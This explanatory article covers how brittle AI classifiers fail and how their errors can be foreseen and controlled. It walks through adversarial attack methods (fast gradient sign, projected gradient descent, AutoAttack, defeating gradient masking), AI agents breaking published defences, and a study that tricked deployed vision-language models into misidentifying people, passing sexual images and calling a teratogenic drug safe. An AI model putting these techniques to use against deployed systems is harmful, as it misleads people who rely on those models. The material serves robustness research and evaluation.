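# Foreseeability and controllability of misclassification by brittle AI classifiers

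## What a classifier is, how it fails, and what foreseeing and controlling failure mean

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels. It might label a photograph "cat", "dog" or "ship", or an email "spam" or "not spam". Most image classifiers are now neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted during training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Many of these networks score well on ordinary test images but give a wrong label after a change that would not mislead a person, such as a slight tilt of the camera. Researchers call such classifiers brittle. Before using one, people need to predict how it will fail and how often, and then keep those failures from doing damage. Most of the evidence concerns images, but text classifiers have similar weaknesses. So do vision-language models, which take images and text, answer in text,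 and can therefore serve as classifiers.

### From an image to a label

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each stored as three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for the brightness of red, green and blue. For an image of 800 by 600 pixels, the classifier receives only a list of 1,440,000 numbers. In the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) call the difference between such a list and its meaning the semantic gap. Engineers let a program learn from examples because there is no obvious way to write rules that turn the list into "cat".

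The simplest learned classifier is linear. For each label, it multiplies every input number by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a score. It outputs the label with the highest score. The lecture's example is a toy image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The score for "dog" is 1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9. Other weights and constants give −96.8 for "cat" and 60.75 for "ship", so the output is "dog". A linear classifier can only draw straight boundaries between labels, so it fails when, for example, one label occupies two opposite quarters of a plane and another label occupies the other two. A neural network overcomes this limit by stacking many linear layers with a simple non-linear step between them. Its last layer still produces one score per label, and the highest score still determines the output.

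To turn scores into confidences, most networks apply the softmax function. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all:

confidence in label k = exp(score k) / (exp(score 1) + exp(score 2) + …)

In another of the lecture's examples, the classifier gives a photograph of a cat a score of 3.2 for the correct label and scores of 5.1 and −1.7 for two wrong labels. The exponentials of these scores are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, which give confidences of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The classifier therefore outputs a wrong label with confidence 0.87.

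A confidence of 0.87 does not necessarily mean an 87% chance of being right. Softmax turns any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so a classifier whose only labels are "cat", "dog" and "ship" will assign confidences to those three labels even when given a photograph of a teapot. The confidences also depend on the scale of the scores. If all three scores in the cat example double, their order stays the same, but the confidence in the wrong label rises from 0.87 to 0.98. A developer has to measure whether confidence matches how often the classifier is right.

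### Training data and test data

Training requires a measure of how bad the current weights are, called the loss. It is usually the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct label. For the cat above it is −log(0.13), or 2.04; it would be 0 if the correct label had confidence 1. Training changes the weights to lower the average loss over a set of labelled images, the training data. A low loss on those images is little evidence that the classifier will do well on new ones, since a program that had only memorised them would also have a low loss. Developers therefore keep other labelled images back. They use one part, the validation data, to choose between settings, and another, the test data, to estimate performance on new images. Li and colleagues tell students to run the test set only once, at the end, because if a developer uses test results to pick settings, those results no longer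 reliably estimate performance on new data.

Research on brittleness often uses two public image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers at three per pixel. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, and most studies use a version with 1,000 labels. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) uses ImageNet images at 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers each.

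Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Its weakness is that researchers typically assume the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, whereas a classifier in use may face different, noisy or hostile surroundings, as Modas (2022) notes in the doctoral thesis *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*.

### How classifiers fail

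*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave. Researchers usually also require the change to be very slight. For example, someone can make a classifier label a photograph of a cat as "dog" by shifting each of the photograph's colour values by a few steps, in a pattern computed for the purpose. A person who compares the two photographs sees the same cat.

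Geometric changes can cause errors without anyone designing them. For example, a shoe lies askew on a conveyor belt, the camera above photographs it pointing twenty degrees to the left, and the classifier outputs "bag". An attacker could also search for the angle that does the most harm.

Classifiers can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, those unlike the training data, which the technical literature calls out-of-distribution. Modas gives the example of a fish on a grass field, which a classifier may label "rabbit" because its training images showed rabbits on grass. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) distinguishes inputs from a new domain, like the fish, from inputs from new classes, like the teapot among cats, dogs and ships. A better classifier would label the fish correctly, since "fish" is on the list of labels, but no label on the list is right for the teapot,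 so the only good response is to withhold one. Both are cases of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a classifier trained on and those it receives in use. Some definitions of out-of-distribution data are broader. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues includes any data collected at a different time from the training data, and possibly under different conditions, which would cover much of what any working classifier receives.

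### Perturbation budgets and threat models

A test that deliberately changes an image needs a limit on the size of the change, because replacing the whole picture could turn a cat into a dog. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and the size of the change is measured with a norm. Two common choices are the l-infinity norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single value, and the l-2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or ordinary straight-line distance. For example, if the four-pixel image 56, 231, 24, 2 becomes 59, 227, 24, 2, the changes are 3, −4, 0 and 0. The l-infinity size is 4 steps and the l-2 size is √(9 + 16) = 5 steps.

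Researchers often divide colour values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. On this scale, an l-infinity budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each colour value move by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps, so a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. All 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image may move at once. An l-2 budget limits the combined size of the changes. With ε = 0.5, an attacker could move one colour value by 127 steps and leave the rest alone, or move every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.3 steps. The two budgets allow such different sets of images that a defence that works under one norm may fail under the other, as *Critical Checkpoints for Evaluating Defence Models Against Adversarial Attack and Robustness* (2022) points out.

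Norms are an imperfect stand-in for what people can see. Engstrom and colleagues observe that two images close enough in norm look alike, but images that look alike need not be close. A small rotation moves nearly every pixel, so it can change pixel values by far more than 8/255 even though a person would hardly notice it. Researchers therefore state the budget for rotations as a range of angles. Images at the same distance from an original can also differ in how much they look like it. The Stanford lecture shows a portrait partly covered, shifted by one pixel, and tinted, all at the same pixel distance from the original.

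The budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies the input changes a classifier is tested against and what the attacker is assumed to know. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, which is harder. Capabilities include the budget and sometimes, as in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023), the number of queries the attacker may send to the classifier. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights and any defence, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. White-box access is a strong assumption, which Vassilev and colleagues justify as a way of testing a system against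 the worst adversary it could have.

### Average, worst case and changed conditions

A developer might test a classifier by turning each image to ten different angles. If the classifier labels every image correctly at nine angles and wrongly at one, and the bad angle differs from image to image, its average accuracy over random angles is 90%. Its worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the label is right at every angle, is 0%. The average is the relevant figure for shoes that fall on a belt at random, whereas the worst case is relevant when an opponent can turn the object at will.

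A developer with only ten angles to check can try them all, but there are far too many possible pixel changes to try. Under a budget of 8/255, each colour value can take up to 17 settings, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so there are about 10 to the power 3,780 possible images around a single photograph. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average, but not the worst case. Researchers therefore use an attack to search for harmful changes, and they report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the strongest attack they tried within the budget. Robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, because a better attack may find errors that this one missed. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because it counts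 only images whose correct label comes with a proof that no change within the budget can alter it.

Accuracy under changed conditions is also an average, but over a different population of images. *CNS-Bench* (2025) measures how far accuracy falls as images take on more snow, or more of the look of a painting or a cartoon. Neither clean accuracy nor robust accuracy determines the result of such a test. Heavy snow changes many colour values by far more than 8 steps, so a classifier that withstood every change within the budget could still fail in a snowstorm. Coping with snow doesn't guarantee that a classifier will withstand an attacker either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues that a classifier that is weak against norm-bounded changes is almost certainly weak in more realistic threat models too. That is plausible for attackers, who often have more freedom than a small budget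 allows, but it doesn't indicate how often errors will occur when nobody is attacking.

### Foreseeing and controlling an error

An error is foreseeable in kind if we can predict that such errors will occur, in rate if we can predict how often, and in the instance if we can predict which input will cause one. The developer of the shoe classifier may know that it sometimes misclassifies tilted shoes without knowing whether this affects one shoe in fifty or one in five thousand. Even a developer who knows the rate may not know which shoes the classifier will get wrong.

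*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) similarly distinguishes predictions for a batch of inputs, such as an average score, from predictions for a single input. It describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. System A's results vary with how winding the road is and system B's with the fog, so one fact about the journey is enough to predict either. Predicting C or D requires both facts, and for E and F, knowing both does not seem to help much. The average does not show these differences, but an owner could choose journeys that are likely to go well only with the predictable systems.

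The same work turns this into a measurement. A forecaster gives each input a probability of success before the outcome is known, and a scoring rule compares the forecast with the outcome. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the two, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of images and wrong on the 10% taken at night. A forecaster who knows only the success rate does best to answer 0.9 every time, and scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 on average. One who also knows which images were taken at night, and that the classifier fails on them, scores 0. The paper defines unpredictability as the score of the best forecaster within a given family and a given budget of data and computation, so foreseeability depends on the effort put into forecasting as well as on the classifier. Someone who sorted the test images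 by time of day might have foreseen errors that nobody could have foreseen from the test average.

*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) treats unpredictability as intrinsic even to "frozen" systems, whose weights no longer change, and names unrepresentative data as one of its main causes. A frozen classifier will normally give the same image the same label every time, but running it on an image shows a developer only the label, not whether it is correct, and the developer can't run it on images that haven't arrived yet. An error rate presupposes a reasonably stable mix of inputs, which doesn't exist when an attacker picks them. A robust accuracy of 60% means that for 40% of the test images, the classifier either was already wrong or was made wrong by some change within the perturbation budget, so it doesn't imply that 40% of decisions in use will be wrong.

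The maker of a car camera that reads speed-limit signs can control its errors in several ways. It can prevent some errors, for example by switching the function off in fog, or make errors rarer by training on more tilted and dirty signs. It can also detect errors, perhaps by checking each reading against a map, or limit their harm by never letting the car speed up because of a sign alone. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses "control" more narrowly, for the ability to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour to keep it within its operating conditions, the stated range of inputs and surroundings in which it is meant to work. The paper uses "validity envelope" for the conditions under which one can predict that a system will work. A system that fails often in general can still be useful if its owner knows its envelope and stays within it.

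These are working definitions, and the law uses both words in its own way. For example, *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) argues that erratic behaviour can be a foreseeable risk in tort law even if the particular incident was not foreseeable.

Different forms of control require different amounts of foresight. Knowing the kind of error is often enough to start making it rarer, since a maker who knows that tilted signs cause trouble can collect more images of them. Deciding whether the remaining errors are tolerable requires knowing how often they occur. Detecting an error requires something close to foreseeing that particular error, though this can happen after the image has arrived, as long as the car has not yet acted on the label. Limiting harm requires the least foresight. A car that never speeds up because of a sign alone is protected against any misread speed limit, even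 on signs that nobody thought to test.

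## Testing with small deliberate changes to the input

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could make accurate image networks mislabel pictures through changes too small for people to notice. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples* (2018), Serban, Poll and Visser trace attacks on learned classifiers back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues fooled linear spam filters by editing the body of an email. Unlike the changes to the pictures, these edits could be as large as the spammer liked.

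The 2013 team used optimisation to find each error. Given an image x and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change r, measured in the l-2 norm, that made the classifier assign the wrong label to x + r while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they used an approximation that balances the size of r against the loss for the wrong label. This method produced an error for every image they tried, in every network they studied.

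They also compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 grey values each, scaled from 0 to 1. Adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per value reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but accuracy was still 51%. A developer who tested only with random noise, even noise sixteen times as large as the adversarial changes, would have missed how small a change could cause errors.

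### Why random changes miss these errors

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in extremely improbable "pockets" scattered near every image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simpler explanation, in which many small effects add up.

Take a linear score with 3,072 inputs, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has colour values, and suppose that every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. Let the score be the lead of the correct label over its nearest rival, so that the label changes when the score falls below 0. With a budget of 8/255, the most harmful change lowers every value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each of these changes lowers the score by only 0.0016, but together they lower it by

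3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 4.8

Now toss a coin to decide whether each value goes up or down. Most of the effects cancel, and what is left grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, so the score typically moves by

√3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 0.09

Suppose the correct label's score leads by 1. An attacker who knows the weights can erase that lead with about a fifth of the maximum allowed change, which is less than two brightness steps per colour value. A random change would erase it only if its effect on the lead were more than eleven times the typical size, and the chance of that is below one in 10²⁸. The developer could therefore test a billion random changes to the image without finding an error, even though a change too small to see would make the classifier fail.

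If each of n inputs can change by at most ε and the weights have average size m, the worst change shifts a linear score by ε × m × n. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even if ε stays the same. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the popular kinds behave nearly linearly over short distances because engineers choose designs that are easy to train. If so, an attack designed for linear classifiers should work on neural networks too.

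### Following the gradient

In a linear classifier, an attacker can read the harmful direction straight off the weights. For a network, the gradient does this job. It is a list that gives, for each input value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses the gradient with respect to the image to raise it, in one step:

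x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇ₓ L the gradient. The sign function reduces each component of the gradient to +1 or −1, so every value in the image moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

For a linear classifier with two labels, this one step is the worst possible change within the budget. With ε = 0.25, it raised one such classifier's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. That is a large budget, but people can still read the digits easily because MNIST images are nearly black and white. The method also worked on networks, and their confidence in the wrong labels was too high to warn of the errors. One MNIST network mislabelled 89.4% of the changed digits with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong labels, and a CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 87.15% of the changed images with an average confidence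 of 96.6% at ε = 0.1.

One straight step is a crude search if the loss curves on the way. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x(t), y)) ]

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
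3. Apply the projection Π, which pulls any value that has moved further than ε from its original back to the limit.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps, and check whether the label has changed.

With a limit of 8 brightness steps and α = 2, a colour value of 100 goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108 if the gradient always pushes it upwards, then stays at 108. If the gradient changes sign on the way, the value moves back down, which can't happen in the one-step attack.

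In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on adversarial examples to make it more resistant. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under a one-step attack with a budget of 8/255, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent, and 45.8% under twenty steps. A developer who had stopped at the one-step attack would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten points.

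To gauge whether a better search would have found inputs with higher loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that their search might have missed isolated points with much higher loss.

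### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Since any attack may miss errors, measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, and a further attack can lower it but never raise it. If 60 of 100 test images survive one attack and a second attack breaks five of those, measured robust accuracy falls to 55%. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing the true value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. They add that the lower bounds obtained from proofs are often far too low.

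A tester can use several attacks that fail for different reasons. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four such attacks into AutoAttack. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set the step size automatically. They begin with large steps and halve the step size when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best result has stopped improving. One version uses the ordinary loss and the other uses a loss explained below. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. It tries random changes and uses the classifier's output scores to decide which to keep. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

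Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, taken from recent papers on defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one network, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. A developer who picked one of the 49 at random and trusted its published figure therefore had about a one-in-four chance of overestimating its robust accuracy by more than 10 points. The conjecture of Mądry and colleagues held up fairly well by comparison. For a CIFAR-10 network from their group, AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

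RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Its organisers test each submitted network themselves, with fixed limits on the size of the change, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. To be admitted, a classifier must have gradients that are generally non-zero, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation while classifying. Croce and colleagues found that defences that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without making harmful changes any rarer. The rules make the figures more comparable but leave some defences unranked.

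The problem is far from solved. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top entry on RobustBench in April 2026 had a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a best known robust accuracy of 42.66%. Making networks resistant also still lowers their clean accuracy, and *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that the gap with ordinary networks has narrowed but remains substantial.

### How evaluations go wrong

A defence can make a gradient-based attack fail by depriving it of useful gradients, without removing any adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. It can happen by accident because of the scale of the classifier's scores. If the correct label's score is 200 higher than every other score, softmax gives the other labels confidences of around 10 to the power −87, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores as 0. The loss and its gradient are then exactly 0. Dividing all the scores by 100 restores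 the gradient without changing any label.

Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network with this fault. Projected gradient descent on the ordinary loss left its accuracy at 79.67%, close to its clean accuracy of 81.30%. The true value can't be above 40.22%, because the full AutoAttack brought it down that far. This is the reason for AutoAttack's second loss, which divides the lead of the correct label by another difference between scores:

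loss = −(score of correct label − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying every score by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged, so large scores cannot flatten it. On another network, with a clean accuracy of 93.52%, the attack reduced accuracy to 89.48% using the ordinary loss and to 0.00% using a version of the new loss. Even Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 35.82%. When an attack with less information does better than one with more, a tester should suspect masked gradients.

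Other defences mask gradients by design, for instance by rounding the image before classifying it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. To get around rounding and similar steps, they ran the classifier unchanged but replaced the obstructing step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

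An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test. After 2018 most researchers knew they should try such attacks on their own defences, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the published defences they examined, most of which had come with attempts at an adaptive evaluation. People who have built a defence may not search hard enough for an attack that breaks it, and each defence needs its own attack. As the RobustBench organisers say, adaptive evaluations take a lot of time and nobody can standardise them.

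A fixed set of attacks has the opposite weakness. It takes little effort to run and gives comparable results, but it may happen to test a particular defence poorly, or designers may tune the defence until the known attacks fail. MeanSparse, an entry on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, is a small-scale example. It adds to the top-ranked network an operation that suppresses small variations in the network's internal values. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 44.78%, against 42.67% for the network without the addition, an apparent gain of about two points. An attack that used a smooth approximation of the added operation reduced the figure to 42.25%, slightly below the best known figure for the original network. The true robust accuracy may be lower still, since this result is also only an upper bound.

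The same thing seems to happen elsewhere. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, lists a later attack by Guo and colleagues that found more errors than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. The review also covers 2025 work by Kassis and colleagues on defences that use an image-generating model to clean each picture before classification. Earlier tests had incorrectly computed the gradients through the cleaning step. With correct gradients and enough repeated runs, the robustness of these defences collapsed.

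### AI agents as testers

Adaptive testing is slow because an expert has to read each defence's code, find out why standard attacks fail, and write one that works. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work. It included 51 real implementations of defences from research code and 24 from a self-study course, whose instructors had rewritten known defences to be easy to analyse. An agent received the code and 1,000 images, and had to return altered versions of the images within a set limit on the size of the changes. The main measure of success was whether the classifier's accuracy on the altered images was less than half its accuracy on the originals.

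Success on the exercises, which use tidy teaching code, was a poor guide to success on the real defences, which use code that researchers published. The best agent on the real defences, running on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 (21%) and 13 of the 24 exercises. An agent running on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises but only about 13% of the real defences.

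The agents had to work through four stages. The best one got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, obtained usable gradients for 22, made the one-step attack work on 13, and made the many-step attack work on 11. Most of its failures therefore came before any attack began. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks. When an agent encountered masked gradients late in the process, it never found the solution.

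Even these agents, though, cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, far less than an expert's time. Their models date from 2024 and early 2025, and many of the obstacles were ordinary software problems that newer agents handle much better, so 21% is a poor estimate of what an agent can do today. Talluri's own tool automates a smaller part of the job. It screens for masked gradients before running attacks that need a lot of compute, and Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did have them. Cheap adaptive testing would matter more to a developer than another fixed benchmark, because it would remove cost as the usual excuse for not testing adaptively.

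### Why adversarial examples exist, and why they transfer

An image that fools one classifier often fools others, a property called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training data. Adversarial examples made for the first network produced a 5.9% error rate in the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. Enlarging the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel value raised the second network's error rate to 43%, while noise of that size produced 2.7%. Because the two networks shared no training images, the errors could not have come from particular images that both had seen.

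Any explanation of adversarial examples must therefore account for transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that transfer occurs because networks are nearly linear and learn similar weights from similar data, so a change that lines up with one network's weights roughly lines up with another's. They also found that wrong labels persisted over a wide, unbroken range as they moved an image further in the harmful direction, which does not fit the view that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both mislabelled an adversarial example made for the deep network, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A strongly non-linear classifier chose the same wrong label as the deep network 54.3% of the time when both were wrong.

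Near-linearity can't fully explain why small changes cause misclassification, as Goodfellow and colleagues accepted. If networks were linear within the range of allowed changes, a one-step attack would lower accuracy as much as a twenty-step attack. But for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was ten percentage points higher under the one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues also found harmful changes that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image.

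A second explanation attributes nearby errors to the number of input dimensions rather than to the classifier. Suppose each input consists of 3,072 independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and a classifier is wrong on 1% of such inputs. Two random inputs typically lie about 78 units apart. Yet the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the normal distribution, implies that at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 units of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found the same effect in *Adversarial Spheres*, where they trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on millions of random points, but a gradient search still found errors near ordinary points.

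In practice, this argument means that a classifier with a very low error rate on random tests can still make errors when its inputs are changed slightly. But photographs are not made up of independent random numbers, and it is unclear how well the theorem applies to them. The argument also doesn't explain why two networks should make the same mistake.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks pick up faint patterns that predict the label but that people do not use. In their view, an adversarial change replaces the faint patterns of one class with those of another. Their main evidence comes from an experiment in which they chose a random label for each CIFAR-10 training image, changed the image slightly until a network gave it that label, and then relabelled it to match. A picture of a dog with an invisible change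 might now carry the label "cat", and to a person nearly the whole collection was mislabelled. A new network trained only on this collection still labelled 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. It can only have learned this from the tiny changes, so they must contain information about real cats and dogs.

This explains why adversarial examples transfer, since networks trained on similar data will find the same predictive patterns. It doesn't explain every adversarial example, though. In a published reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that are just bugs. They do not transfer, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about ordinary images.

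The three explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for part of the effect. The relabelling experiment is the strongest evidence on transfer because it tested the effect of changing the training data, whereas agreement between wrong labels has several possible causes. If faint patterns that predict the labels explain most cases, collecting more ordinary photographs will not remove the problem, because those patterns will predict the labels in the new photographs too. Keeping a classifier's weights secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can still do considerable damage with examples made on a separately trained copy. Mądry and colleagues found that their network's accuracy was 64.2% on examples made this way, compared with 50.0% when the same attack was made on the network itself.

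### Objects, texts and deployed systems

Someone who prints a pattern on an object cannot control every pixel the classifier receives, as they could with a stored image, because the camera may see the object from any side, in any light and at any distance. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) showed in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* that this variation does not reliably protect the classifier. They searched for a surface pattern that would cause an error on average over many simulated views, then 3D-printed a turtle with that pattern. In 100 photographs from various viewpoints, an ImageNet classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and was right twice. The pattern was visible, but people could still easily recognise the turtle.

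Text has no brightness steps, so a test has to limit something else, such as the number of words changed, while requiring the meaning to stay the same. Gradients are also less useful, because a word can't be shifted by a small amount such as 8/255. In *Single Word Change Is All You Need*, Xu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2024) noticed that many of the adversarial texts produced by existing attacks differed from the original in a single word. They built an attack for this case, SP-Attack, and found that a few words had far more influence than the rest. In some tasks, about thirty words, or a tenth of a percent of a 30,000-word vocabulary, accounted for almost half of the changed labels. A developer can try thirty words in every sentence of a test set, whereas the possible changes to an image are too many to try, so part of this weakness is unusually easy to foresee.

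Most of these experiments used research classifiers, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) tested six deployed vision-language models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. The researchers had no access to the models' weights, so they altered images to fool other models and relied on the same changes fooling the deployed ones. In hundreds of attempts to make the models mistake one person for another or accept sexual images they should have rejected, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100%, depending on the model and the task. The researchers also got models to call a genuine news photograph fake, recommend a chosen product, and describe a drug that can cause birth defects as generally safe in pregnancy. The techniques were about a decade old, which suggests that a more inventive attacker would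 do better.

These models followed their rules and answered properly, but about something that wasn't in the picture, so training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't address the problem. The rates also ranged from 22% to 100%, so a developer can't apply a rate measured on one model or task to another.

### Do attackers need tiny changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that this research concentrates on small changes to an input, a restriction that real attackers seldom face. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and a spammer doesn't need to keep an email close to some original. Serban and colleagues make the related point that a classifier cannot distinguish a small change from a large one, so the two are equivalent for security. On this view, robust accuracy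 at 8/255 measures performance under a limit that few attackers would keep to.

One reply, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also makes, is that withstanding small changes is a minimum requirement. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call robustness to small changes a "toy" problem and a necessary but not sufficient condition for real robustness. They consider it still largely unsolved after a decade, even though success is precisely defined and strong automatic attacks exist. That is a good reason to keep it as a research benchmark, but a weaker reason for a particular developer to spend money on it, because a network that improves from 40% to 45% at 8/255 may be no better at classifying a sign with a sticker on it.

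Zhang and colleagues have a more direct answer, at least for vision-language models. They concede that attackers of ordinary classifiers could often do as well with stickers or strange inputs. But when someone asks a chatbot whether a news photograph is genuine, that person is looking at the photograph too. A visible alteration would reveal the attack, so the attacker needs a change small enough that the person has no reason to doubt the chatbot's answer.

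The objection is therefore strongest where nobody compares the input with the output, or where the attacker doesn't care about being noticed. Makers of spam filters should test with whole rewritten messages, and makers of sign readers should test with stickers, dirt and missing signs. For a model that checks images on behalf of people who can see them, tests limited to small pixel changes are close to the real threat. The results of 2026 suggest that developers should expect this kind of error even before running their own tests.

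## Testing with rotations, shifts and unusual poses

Tiny pixel changes rarely do harm unless someone designs them, but a camera can tilt by accident. Engstrom and colleagues measured how much harm rotations and shifts do to ordinary image classifiers. They rotated each test image by up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifted it by up to about 10% of its size, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet. If (u, v) is the position of a pixel measured from the centre, a rotation by θ and a shift of (δu, δv) move it to

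u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

Each change is fully described by a rotation angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift, so a tester can try a grid of values that covers the range. The researchers combined 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts to make 775 versions of each image, and measured worst-case accuracy over all of them.

| Test of a standard network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
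|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random rotation and shift | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst of 775 grid points | 2.8% | 31.4% |

One random change lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNet, so these classifiers would be unreliable even without an attacker. Rotations lowered accuracy more than shifts did. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 24.7% on the grid of rotations alone, compared with 66.2% for shifts alone.

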